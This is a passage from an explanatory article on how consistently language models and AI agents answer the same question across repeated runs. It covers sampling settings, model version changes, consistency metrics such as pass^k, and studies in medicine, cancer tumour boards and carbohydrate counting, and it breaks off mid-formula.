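Hospitals and banks often can't set the temperature to zero, because Anthropic's newer models accept only 1.0. Setting top_k to 1 would have the same effect as temperature zero, since it limits each draw to the most probable token. But AWS's reference page for one of Anthropic's newest models, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists top_k as unsupported. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the model also determines when and how much to think, and a request to turn thinking off returns an error.

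Developers can easily miss restrictions on a model's settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, written for customers who use the model through OpenRouter, the temperature setting has no effect on that model. A developer who sets it to zero may wrongly believe she has made her agent repeatable.

OpenAI lets developers set a reasoning effort, from "none" to "max" on some models. This controls how much the model reasons, not how randomly it picks tokens. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a user-compiled table in which reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its effort is "none". The table is unofficial but consistent with OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.4. On such models, developers must choose between reasoning and a low temperature.

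If the provider fixes the temperature at 1, the doctor asking about a suspected infection will again get answers that split 60–40, unless the model's reasoning widens the gap before it generates the final word.

### When the model itself changes

Developers request a model by name, but that name may not always refer to the same system. OpenAI's documentation lists a version dated 23 April 2026 as the default for "gpt-5.5". OpenAI routes requests for "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a provider switched a name to a newer version without announcing it, a bank's agent might start refusing applicants it would have approved the week before, even though the bank had changed nothing.

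A bank can avoid being switched to a different model without notice by requesting a dated version, but only until the provider retires that version. Providers routinely retire models. OpenAI, for example, set 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. It is much less clear how often providers make unannounced changes and how much decisions shift when they do.

Repeatability requires the same model on both runs, so a different answer from a changed model is not, strictly speaking, a failure of repeatability. But a customer can't tell whether the model changed or the same model gave a different answer. A tester who asks a question 100 times in one afternoon can't tell either, and has to ask it again on later dates.

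### Ten repetitions of the same exam

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM (2025) measured how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same question. They asked a range of open models each question ten times and counted a model as consistent on that question if at least nine answers matched. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, which uses five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. The threshold is demanding, since a model that chose between two options with 60–40 odds would meet it by chance only about 5 percent of the time.

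Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were much less consistent at higher temperatures. On average, they were consistent on 69 percent of the general questions at a temperature of 0.3, 46 percent at 0.7 and 32 percent at 1.0. On the medical questions, the averages were 64, 42 and 35 percent.

As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of the general questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered consistently fell from 79 to 50 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 64.5 to 61.6 percent. A hospital that compared models by accuracy alone would hardly notice the drop in consistency.

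Larger models were also more consistent. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96 to 99 percent of the general questions at a temperature of 0.3, and on at least 87 percent at 1.0. However, larger models may have seen more of the test questions in training, and memorised answers are likely to be consistent. The published version of the study, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026), extended the small group to models of up to 10 billion parameters and reported a typical consistency of 50 to 85 percent, still well below that of the larger models.

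Fine-tuning the models, or training them further, on medical material had no reliable effect on consistency. At 0.3, MedAlpaca was consistent on 49 percent of the medical questions, compared with 20 percent for the Llama model it was built from. But BioMistral was consistent on 75 percent, slightly less than the 79 percent for the Mistral model it was built from.

Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. That may be right for exam questions, where a strong model usually gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. It is less likely to hold for cases like Mrs. Lind's, on which doctors disagree. The researchers also capped most answers at three tokens, which left the models no room to reason, and they ran no tests at temperature zero. Their results are good evidence about sampling but weak evidence about how today's reasoning models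 behave.

### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

Sampling and changes in batch size produce random noise, which becomes visible when the same question is asked enough times and the answers disagree. A steady bias is harder to spot. If a model has learned from its training data to underrate pain in some group of patients, it may do so on every run. In the IBM study, BioMistral at a temperature of 0.3 was consistently right on 25 percent of the medical questions and consistently wrong on 49 percent. Repeating the questions it consistently got wrong would have made its answers look more trustworthy.

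Lowering the temperature can make a model consistently wrong on questions it previously got right some of the time. When the IBM researchers lowered it from 1.0 to 0.3 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of general questions that the model got consistently right rose from 43 to 58 percent, but the share it got consistently wrong also rose, from 7 to 22 percent.

To find a consistent bias, a tester has to compare the model's answers with an independent standard, or change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or the applicant's race. Hardware and software can also cause consistent differences. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation may give different results on different GPUs or software versions, even though each repeats its own result exactly. Two hospitals could therefore run the same model at temperature zero and give the same patient opposite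 advice, even if each hospital gets an identical answer every time it repeats the question.

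## How is consistency across repeated runs measured?

To measure repeatability, a tester gives a system the same input many times and compares the results. For single answers, the tester only has to decide what counts as a match and how to summarise the matches. For an agent that takes many steps, there is more to compare, including whether it finished the task, what it did along the way and how much it spent. Both kinds of test need more runs than most people expect.

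### Counting agreement

Suppose a tester asks about Mrs. Lind ten times and gets "restart today" seven times and "wait a week" three times. The *share of identical answers* is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, here 70 percent. *Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two runs picked at random differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21 of them contain one "restart" and one "wait", so the disagreement is 47 percent. If the three minority answers had all been different ("wait a week", "wait two weeks" and "stop for good"), the share of identical answers would still be 70 percent, but the disagreement would rise to 53 percent.

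When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose five runs put Mrs. Lind's risk of another bleed at 4, 4, 6, 6 and 10 percent. The mean is 6, the standard deviation is about 2.4, and the coefficient is 0.41. Because the coefficient has no units, a tester can use it to compare the spread of answers measured in different units, such as dollars and minutes.

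The coefficient is a poor guide to decisions, though. If the same five runs had reported the chance of *not* bleeding, the mean would have been 94 percent and the coefficient only 0.03. The coefficient also does not depend on the decision threshold. Mrs. Lind should wait if her risk is above 5 percent, so two of the five estimates support restarting and three support waiting. If every estimate doubled, the coefficient would stay at 0.41, but all five would support waiting.

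### How little five runs prove

Studies of agents and of hospital cases often run each question only five times. Five matching answers are weak evidence that a system is repeatable. If the true chance of a different answer were 45 percent on each run, all five answers would still match 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent, of the time. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level (one-sided), five matches rule out only chances higher than 45 percent.

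If n runs all give the same answer, the chance of a different answer is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95 percent confidence. This limit is 26 percent after ten matching answers and 14 percent after twenty. It takes 59 matching answers to get below 5 percent and 299 to get below 1 percent. These limits assume that the runs are independent and that nothing about the system changes.

Running a model five times on each of 200 cases may give a decent estimate of how often its decisions differ between runs overall, which is enough to choose between two models. But a doctor can't tell from this estimate whether a particular patient's case is a close one, where the model's decision may change from run to run.

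### A framework for clinical answers

Shyr and colleagues gave three models 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases from a research network for undiagnosed diseases. They ran each question and case 100 times under each of five reasoning instructions, at a temperature of 0.5, and collected 912,000 answers. They define repeatability as agreement between runs with the same instruction, and reproducibility as agreement between runs with different instructions.

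They measured each in two ways. The semantic measures compare what the answers mean. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Semantic repeatability is (1 + s)/2, where s is the average similarity between pairs of answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The internal measures use the probabilities from which the model draws each token. If H is the average entropy of those probabilities, in bits, then internal repeatability is

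1 − H / log₂ k,

where k is the number of candidate tokens, here 30. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one token is certain and 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely.

Reasoning instructions affected the scores differently across models. Asking ChatGPT-4 to update probabilities step by step made its answers more similar in meaning from run to run, but the same instruction lowered the internal repeatability of the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest semantic reproducibility. The scores also differed less between instructions for the undiagnosed patients than for the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had no memorised patterns for these unpublished cases, or because the longer case histories allowed less variation.

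Under four of the five instructions, ChatGPT-4's repeatability did not differ significantly between the exam questions it got right and those it got wrong. Under the fifth, the intuitive style, internal repeatability was higher for correct diagnoses. Reproducibility was not significantly linked to accuracy. On this evidence, a hospital could not use how consistently a model answers to decide which diagnoses to trust.

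The formulas behind these measures can give a high consistency score even when the recommendation changes between runs. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a 100-token answer except one, where "restart" and "wait" are equally likely. The average entropy is 0.01 bits and internal repeatability is 0.998, yet half the patients are told to restart and half to wait. Two long answers that differ only in their recommendation may also have very similar embeddings.

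A different problem with the reproducibility scores is that they can be high even when the model's decisions are inconsistent. Shyr and colleagues average the embeddings of the 100 runs under each instruction and compare the averages. A model that chose at random between two options under every instruction would have nearly the same average each time, so it would look almost perfectly reproducible. For internal reproducibility, they compare average entropies, but a model that consistently chose "restart" under one instruction and "wait" under another could have the same entropy under both. For a decision with a few clear options, counting how often the model chooses each one is simpler and safer.

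### Succeeding every time

Testers usually record whether an agent that rebooks flights or issues refunds completed its task. The best-known measure of repeated success is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task on all of k separate attempts. It comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. It is less suitable for tasks such as bank transfers, where a failed attempt can send a customer's money to the wrong account and can't simply be discarded.

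If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, pass^k is p^k. At 80 percent, an agent has a 0.8⁸ = 16.8 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. But a tester doesn't know p. She has only n runs with c successes, and the standard estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate is the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one of them avoids both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2 percent.

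*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and concludes that the chance of eight users in a row having a good experience is only 2.2 percent. That misreads the estimate. If the agent's true success rate is 80 percent, the chance is 16.8 percent.

The standard formula gives such a different figure because it is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test. Suppose p is 0.8 and many testers each do ten runs. About 11 percent of them see ten successes and estimate pass^8 at 100 percent. Another 27 percent see nine and estimate 20 percent, and 30 percent see eight and estimate 2.2 percent. The remaining 32 percent see fewer than eight and estimate zero. These estimates average 16.8 percent, the true value, but only the testers who see nine successes get close to it. If the testers instead raised their observed success rates to the eighth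 power, their estimates would average 29 percent, which is too high.

Neither method can give a precise estimate from only ten runs. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is 44 to 97 percent, so its pass^8 could be less than 1 percent or more than 80 percent. Testers can get a more precise estimate by averaging pass^k over many tasks or by running each task many more than k times.

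Agarwal and colleagues, who work at PayPal, tested a customer-support agent based on GPT-5.2 on five tasks with simulated customers of different temperaments. They repeated each pairing of task and customer 16 times. The agent completed payments and withdrawals every time. It succeeded in 88 to 94 percent of runs when checking refund eligibility, depending on the customer, but pass^8, the estimated probability that eight runs would all succeed, was only 0.23 to 0.50.

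A single run accounts for the width of that range, since 14 successes in 16 runs give a pass^8 of 0.23 and 15 give 0.50. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because 16 successes in a row are compatible with a true pass^8 as low as 0.22. In another test, the researchers restarted the refund task eight times from an early checkpoint, and the agent succeeded three times. They reported a 95 percent interval of 14 to 69 percent for its success rate from that point and advised readers to treat such figures as provisional.

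Repeating identical runs leaves out much of what happens in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore combines repeated runs with changes to the task and tool failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, measures each of these separately.

### The Princeton measures

Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Four concern consistency across repeated runs. For outcome consistency, they calculate the share p of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, take

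(2p − 1)²,

and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The formula is closely related to pairwise disagreement. If D is the chance that one run succeeds and another fails, the score equals 1 − 2D.

Two measures compare an agent's actions between runs. Suppose the hospital's agent opens Mrs. Lind's record, reads the guideline, checks her blood test and drafts an order. On the next run it checks the blood test before reading the guideline. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and the two runs score 1 because they contain the same four actions. The second counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. Two of the four actions must be changed to make the sequences match, so the score is 1 − 2/4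 = 0.5.

The fourth measure covers cost, time and the number of calls to outside services. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for each quantity, then convert the average, v, into a score, e^(−v). If the standard deviation is on average 40 percent of the mean, the score is 0.67.

Three more measures concern robustness, defined as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. To test robustness to rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. For the second test, they made about one tool call in five hit a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, though some recovered on a retry. The third test changed the format of dates and the names of data fields.

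The other five measures cover whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, how often it breaks rules and how serious the breaches are. An overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence estimates. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Results for 15 models

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, reading files and running code. They also used 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, dropping the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent did every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so for those models the variation comes from causes such as rounding and batching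 rather than sampling. Reasoning models ran on their providers' default settings.

The team publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. These are the lowest and highest among the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
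| Similar use of resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |

An outcome consistency of 0.70 is near the middle of the list but not very high. An agent would score about that if its runs all agreed on a little over half of its tasks and split four to one on the rest. Every agent also repeated its mix of actions more consistently than their order, so a hospital auditor might find the same checks in most records but in a different order.

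Most agents handled faults well, and eight of the 15 lost no accuracy. Rewording caused more trouble for many of them. This is surprising because a failed tool call seems like a bigger obstacle than a typo. The faults may have been easy to recover from, since an agent can often try again.

Newer models are more accurate, but Rabanser and colleagues found that their reliability had improved only a little over two years, mostly on τ-bench. On Princeton's *taubench airline* pages, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3 percent of runs, with an outcome consistency of 0.795, and GPT-5.5, released about four months later, succeeded in 79.5 percent, with an outcome consistency of 0.829. With only 26 tasks, the consistency gain is too small to mean much, since a single task that went from a three-two split to the same outcome in all five runs would raise the score by 0.037.

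An agent's consistency can vary a lot with the kind of task. GPT-5.5's combined consistency score, which covers outcomes, actions and resources, was 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The airline agent in τ-bench has a limited set of tools and rules, while an agent searching the open web for GAIA can go about a task in many ways. Similarly, a bank's agent that processes standard refunds consistently may not investigate a suspicious transaction as consistently.

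Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but the IBM researchers found larger models much more repeatable on exam questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Another possible reason is that weaker agents fail the same tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one software set-up per benchmark, and they acknowledge that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy. The preprint's outcome formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task without a unanimous result, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Princeton also reports that agents could reach the GAIA answers during the earlier tests, through a stored file or copies on the web. The team corrected the formula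 and closed the leaks it had found before publishing the final results.

### Testing the measures

An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. This is not just a theoretical oddity. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded in only 16.7 percent of runs, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 was the fifth highest. A consistency score therefore needs an accuracy score beside it. Four imaginary agents show how the measures differ:

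| Agent | Average success | True outcome consistency | Expected score with five runs | True pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every task | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Has even odds on every task | 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.4% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 16.8% |
| Always succeeds on 8 tasks in 10, never on the other 2 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The coin-flipping agent should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. Five tosses can't split evenly, and they come out three to two in 20 of the 32 possible sequences, four to one in 10, and unanimous in 2. The average score is therefore (20 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.36 + 2 × 1)/32 = 0.2. With n runs the average is 1/n, so with only two runs the agent would score 0.5 on average.

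The formula (nS − 1)/(n − 1) corrects this bias, where S is the average score from n runs per task. For the 15 agents, it changes the range from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84. The order of the agents stays the same because each did five runs, but uncorrected scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

Outcome consistency also doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. Suppose a lending agent should approve a $10,000 loan, but it refuses the loan on one run, approves $50,000 on the next and deletes the file on the third. It scores 1 because it failed on all three runs. The Princeton tracker describes the measure as a check on whether the agent returns the same final response every time, but the formula uses only success and failure. The measures of action mix and order might show the difference in this case, but they might not if the agent took the same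 steps and entered different amounts.

The robustness score has a similar gap. If an agent gets 50 tasks right under the original wording and a different 50 right after rewording, its accuracy is unchanged, so it scores 1 even though 100 results have changed. Rewordings can also change the facts by accident. In one example from Rabanser and colleagues, a traveller with "3 checked bags" becomes one with "a few bags with me---three total", and an agent could reasonably ask whether he wants to check them. The example comes from a set of looser rewordings that they did not use for their main results.

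Neither pass^k nor outcome consistency works for Mrs. Lind's case, because doctors disagree about which recommendation would count as a success. Doctors can still count how often the agent recommends each option across repeated runs, and see whether it checks the same facts before making a recommendation.

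## Does the same patient get the same answer twice?

When the decision is a close one, the same patient often gets different answers. In March and April 2025, Landon and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania asked six models about four hospital cases, five times per case. The recommendation changed at least once in half of the 24 model-case pairs. Later studies of cancer treatment and carbohydrate counting found variation in newer models too, but a few studies report agreement of about 90 percent or more. Much of the difference between these results comes from how researchers define agreement. All of these studies test single answers to a written question or a photograph, so they are weak evidence about agents that open records and order tests.

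### Four hospital decisions

Each case ended in a yes-or-no question. The first patient has heart failure, and his haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) has just fallen to 6.9, below the usual transfusion threshold of 7. A transfusion would correct that, but the extra fluid could strain his heart. The second is the woman Mrs. Lind is based on. The third is recovering from pneumonia and wants to go home, but his creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has risen from 1.6 to 1.85 since yesterday. The fourth must stop the blood thinner apixaban before a procedure on her blood vessels, and her doctors are considering "bridging", which means giving her a shorter-acting one in the meantime.

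| Decision | Majority advice of the six models | Models with all five runs alike | Split four to one | Split three to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse today? | 4 yes, 2 no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Restart apixaban? | 3 yes, 3 no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discharge today? | 3 yes, 3 no | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Bridge? | 1 yes, 5 no | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Landon and colleagues put each case to each model five times and report the share of answers that were identical. The lowest share they found was 0.60, which is the worst possible score, because five yes-or-no answers can't split more evenly than three to two. A fair coin would average 0.69, because five tosses sometimes agree by luck. Grok 3 averaged 0.65 over the four cases, so there is no sign here that its advice was more consistent than coin tosses. GPT-4o and GPT-o1 averaged 0.90, and OpenEvidence, a model trained on medical literature, scored 1, meaning its answer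 to a given case never changed. Five runs per case are too few to prove much about any one model.

Of the 30 replies, 17 recommended restarting apixaban, and the advice in the other 13 varied. The models that mostly recommended holding the drug suggested waiting anywhere from 4 to 14 days, and two of them raised a low preventive dose as an option in the meantime. These answers all count as "hold", even though stopping for four days carries a different stroke risk from stopping for two weeks.

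Most models gave the same answer to the discharge question every time, but three answered yes and three answered no. A hospital that tested only one of them would have concluded that its advice was stable, but changing supplier could then have reversed that advice for every similar patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended keeping the patient in hospital on all five runs, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

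OpenEvidence was the most consistent model, but its answers were also the shortest, and on the apixaban question they were the only ones that left out the patient's stroke risk. Grok was the least consistent, and its answers were by far the longest. This fits the pattern in which long reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge, though six models are too few to establish it. None of the six models' answers explicitly described the case as uncertain. A doctor who asked once would have received a recommendation, often with supporting guidelines cited, and no indication that asking again might reverse it.

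All six models were in use by spring 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. No one seems to have published results for the same four cases on newer models, but researchers have run similar tests on other decisions.

### Cancer treatment plans

At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists agree on a treatment plan for each cancer patient. In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) submitted 242 gynaecological cancer cases from a Turkish university hospital's board to ChatGPT-5, each three times on the same day. The core recommendations were identical across all three runs in only 90 cases (37 percent).

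The model's answers differed most often on the choice of drug treatment (34 percent of the inconsistent cases), followed by surgery (23 percent) and genetic testing (16 percent). The model was consistent in 43 percent of early-stage cases but 29 percent of advanced ones. It was also less consistent when the board had recommended genetic testing or when newer drugs were relevant. Doctors would most want a reliable second opinion in advanced cases, because these patients often have more treatments to choose from and there is weaker evidence for choosing between them.

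An earlier study of breast cancer found almost the same rate. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) had different users submit 362 cases to ChatGPT-4.0, three times each. The answers were entirely consistent for 32 percent of the patients. Liao and colleagues counted the other 68 percent as varying in "content and formatting", so some of those patients may have received the same advice laid out differently.

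Some of the differences were in the treatment recommended. A post by the Dana-Farber cancer centre, which OncoDaily (2025) republished, describes a 43-year-old woman whose breast cancer had spread to her bones. ChatGPT recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a type of drug that slows the growth of cancer cells, in one run of three, and drugs to protect her bones in one run of three. For another patient, a 59-year-old woman whose breast had been removed because of a 2-millimetre tumour, ChatGPT suggested considering radiotherapy in two runs of three, but none of the experts recommended it.

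A consistency rate near a third is far lower than what Landon and colleagues found, but they tested single yes-or-no decisions, while a cancer plan has many parts. If we drew three of Landon's five runs at random for each model and case, all three would match every time for a unanimous model, 40 percent of the time for a four-to-one split and 10 percent for a three-to-two split. The average over the 24 pairings of model and case is 62.5 percent. Now suppose a cancer plan has five parts, and each stays the same across three runs in 82 percent of cases, independently of the others. All five would then stay the same in only 0.82⁵, or 37 percent, of cases. ChatGPT-5 could therefore be more consistent on each separate decision than the models in the hospital study and still produce the figure that Asoglu and colleagues report.

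In their data, consistency depends heavily on how it is measured. They also rated the similarity of the three answers from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical), and the average over the same 242 cases was 4.06. Most plans were evidently very similar but differed in at least one important recommendation. The stricter count matters more to a patient if the recommendation that changed was about her surgery.

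### Where the high figures come from

In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies covering 3,845 patients. They contrast stability of 32 percent for ChatGPT in breast cancer with 100 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in head and neck cancer, and suggest that stability varies substantially between models.

The 100 percent figure is hard to confirm. The review's source for it is *Assessing the use of the novel tool Claude 3* (Schmidl, Hütten and colleagues, 2024), which tested an older model, Claude 3 Opus, on 50 patients. The article describes entering each case in a new session with no follow-up questions, and it reports no test of repeated queries. *Author's response to letter to editor* (Schmidl, Hütten and colleagues, 2026), a reply to a letter about the study, lists reproducibility among the limitations of current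 models and adds that small changes in how the researchers presented a case could alter the recommendation. Until someone traces the figure to an experiment, it shouldn't count as evidence that one model family is perfectly stable.

Even a sound figure could be compared with few others. Only 9 of the 31 studies in the review repeated their queries, and only 3 fully reported settings such as the temperature. When a study reports that a model agreed with the tumour board in 90 percent of cases, the reader usually can't tell whether a second run would have agreed in the same cases.

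Other high figures come from comparing the grades given to answers instead of the advice in them. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, researchers asked ChatGPT 16 questions that patients might ask about a disorder of the penis, then repeated them four days later, in late 2025. For 14 of the 16 questions (87.5 percent), the accuracy grade was the same both times. The review *Large language models in cancer* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 answered 154 questions on head and neck cancer with 94.1 percent consistency. Surgeons graded the answers for accuracy in that study as well. If one run told Mrs. Lind to restart today and the next told her to wait a week, a grader who found both defensible would give them the same grade.

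High agreement between grades can also arise largely by chance. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in head and neck oncology* reports that surgeons gave the two models the same grade on 85.1 percent of 154 questions. But they gave the top grade to 92.2 percent of one model's answers and 89.6 percent of the other's, and two unrelated sets of grades with those proportions would match about 83 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.12. The study compares two models, not two runs of one, but grades for repeated runs can also match largely by chance when nearly every answer gets the top grade.

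The kind of question matters too. Questions about symptoms or prevention often have a standard answer that a model can repeat, so agreement on them is weak evidence that a model will be consistent on close decisions. Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, tested this more directly with nine questions about bone injuries from overuse in athletes. Experts had fully agreed on the answers to three, partly agreed on three, and failed to reach consensus on three. Three people using separate devices put each question to five systems in October 2025, and two reviewers scored the sets of answers from 1 (inconsistent) to 3 (nearly identical).

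ChatGPT with GPT-5 scored highest, at 2.56, and Microsoft Copilot lowest, at 1.89. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Perplexity and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored about 2.2. The systems were slightly less stable on questions where experts disagreed, averaging 2.03 compared with 2.30 on the others, but their answers varied noticeably even on questions with an agreed answer. The difference could easily be due to the choice of questions, since each group had only three. The questions also called for long explanations, which leave more room for changes of emphasis than a choice between two treatments.

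Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, use "consistency" differently, to mean that a model's answers to related questions don't conflict. They asked three models 75 questions about high blood pressure. Cardiologists judged 47 percent of GPT-4o's answers consistent in this sense, 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's and 67 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. A doctor would want to know if a model recommended one blood pressure target in one answer and another in the next. But the researchers asked each model each question only once, so the study can't show whether a contradiction would persist or arose by chance.

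### Counting carbohydrates from a photograph

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin according to the carbohydrate in a meal, and some apps now use a model to estimate that amount from a photograph. The model's answer can therefore directly determine the dose. A person who takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate needs 4 units for a meal containing 40 grams. If the app estimates 90 grams and she follows it, she takes 9 units, and her blood sugar can fall dangerously low.

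Street, who writes a blog about diabetes technology, tested how consistently AI models estimate the carbohydrates in a photographed meal and summarised the results in Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*. Street sent 13 photographs of real meals to four models more than 500 times each, 26,904 queries in all. The prompt was adapted from iAPS, an open-source system that automates insulin delivery. Every query used the model's lowest temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so an app developer could not have removed the variation by turning it down.

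The table gives the typical coefficient of variation and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for a photo, converted into units of insulin at one unit per 10 grams.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
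| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The largest gap came from a photo of paella. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams, which means a dose of 5.5 units on one query and 48.4 on another. An overdose of that size could kill. However, these were the two most extreme of more than 500 answers, and the gap between extremes tends to grow with more queries. A user who photographs one plate of paella is unlikely to get either extreme, but if she did, she probably wouldn't know, because the app shows her only one number.

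The share of queries that would have caused a serious error is a better guide to everyday risk. Diabettech had good reference values for five of the meals, from packet labels or weighed portions. On those meals, 37 percent of GPT-5.4's estimates and 12 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have led to an insulin dose that was wrong by more than 2 units. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12 percent of queries would have led to an error of more than 5 units. Its worst estimate would have added 11.3 units to the dose for a meal with 34 grams of carbohydrate, which needs only 3.4 units. None of Claude's estimates would have caused an error above 2 units.

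### The cheese sandwich

One of the five meals was a cheese sandwich. The packet lists 20 grams of carbohydrate per slice of bread, and the cheese adds almost nothing, so the correct total is 40 grams. Claude estimated about 28 grams in all 510 queries, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 percent. Both Gemini models also gave roughly 28. Anyone using these estimates would take about 1.2 units too little insulin each time. GPT-5.4 overestimated, with an average of 74 grams, and its answers varied widely.

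Claude's estimates for the sandwich were almost perfectly repeatable. It was just as consistent in misidentifying a Bakewell tart, which it called a Linzer torte 510 times out of 510. Street advises users to ask three to five times and distrust the answer if the estimates vary a lot. That would catch many of the wild paella estimates but miss the sandwich error, because three models gave consistent estimates that matched one another and were all wrong by 12 grams.

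The models' confidence scores were also poor predictors of accuracy. The prompt asked for a score between 0 and 1 for each food, and the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.01 for Claude and between −0.17 and 0.17 for the others, so confidence accounted for at most about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a score above 0.9 to 86 percent of all food items. Claude's estimates were off by an average of 17.3 grams when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 grams when it was lower, so an app that hid low-confidence estimates would have hidden many of Claude's better ones.

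Over 500 repetitions measure precisely how much a model varies on one photo, but the comparison between confidence and accuracy rests on only 13 meals, and the dosing errors on five. A few unusual foods could change either result. Street is the sole author and released the work as a preprint, described as "being submitted to Diabetologia for peer review", so its figures are provisional. The central finding, that estimates vary on an identical photo, depends less on Street's judgement than the accuracy claims do, because it requires no reference values.

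### The same meal from another angle

People don't photograph a meal twice from exactly the same position. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026), a peer-reviewed study in JMIR Diabetes, measured how much such differences affect AI models' nutrient estimates. The study used 20 pairs of photos, each pair showing one meal. In ten pairs the camera had moved, and in the other ten someone had rearranged the dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 estimated the nutrients in each photo 60 times.

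If Y_A and Y_B are single estimates from photos A and B, and μ_A and μ_B are their averages over many runs, then the expected squared difference between the two estimates is

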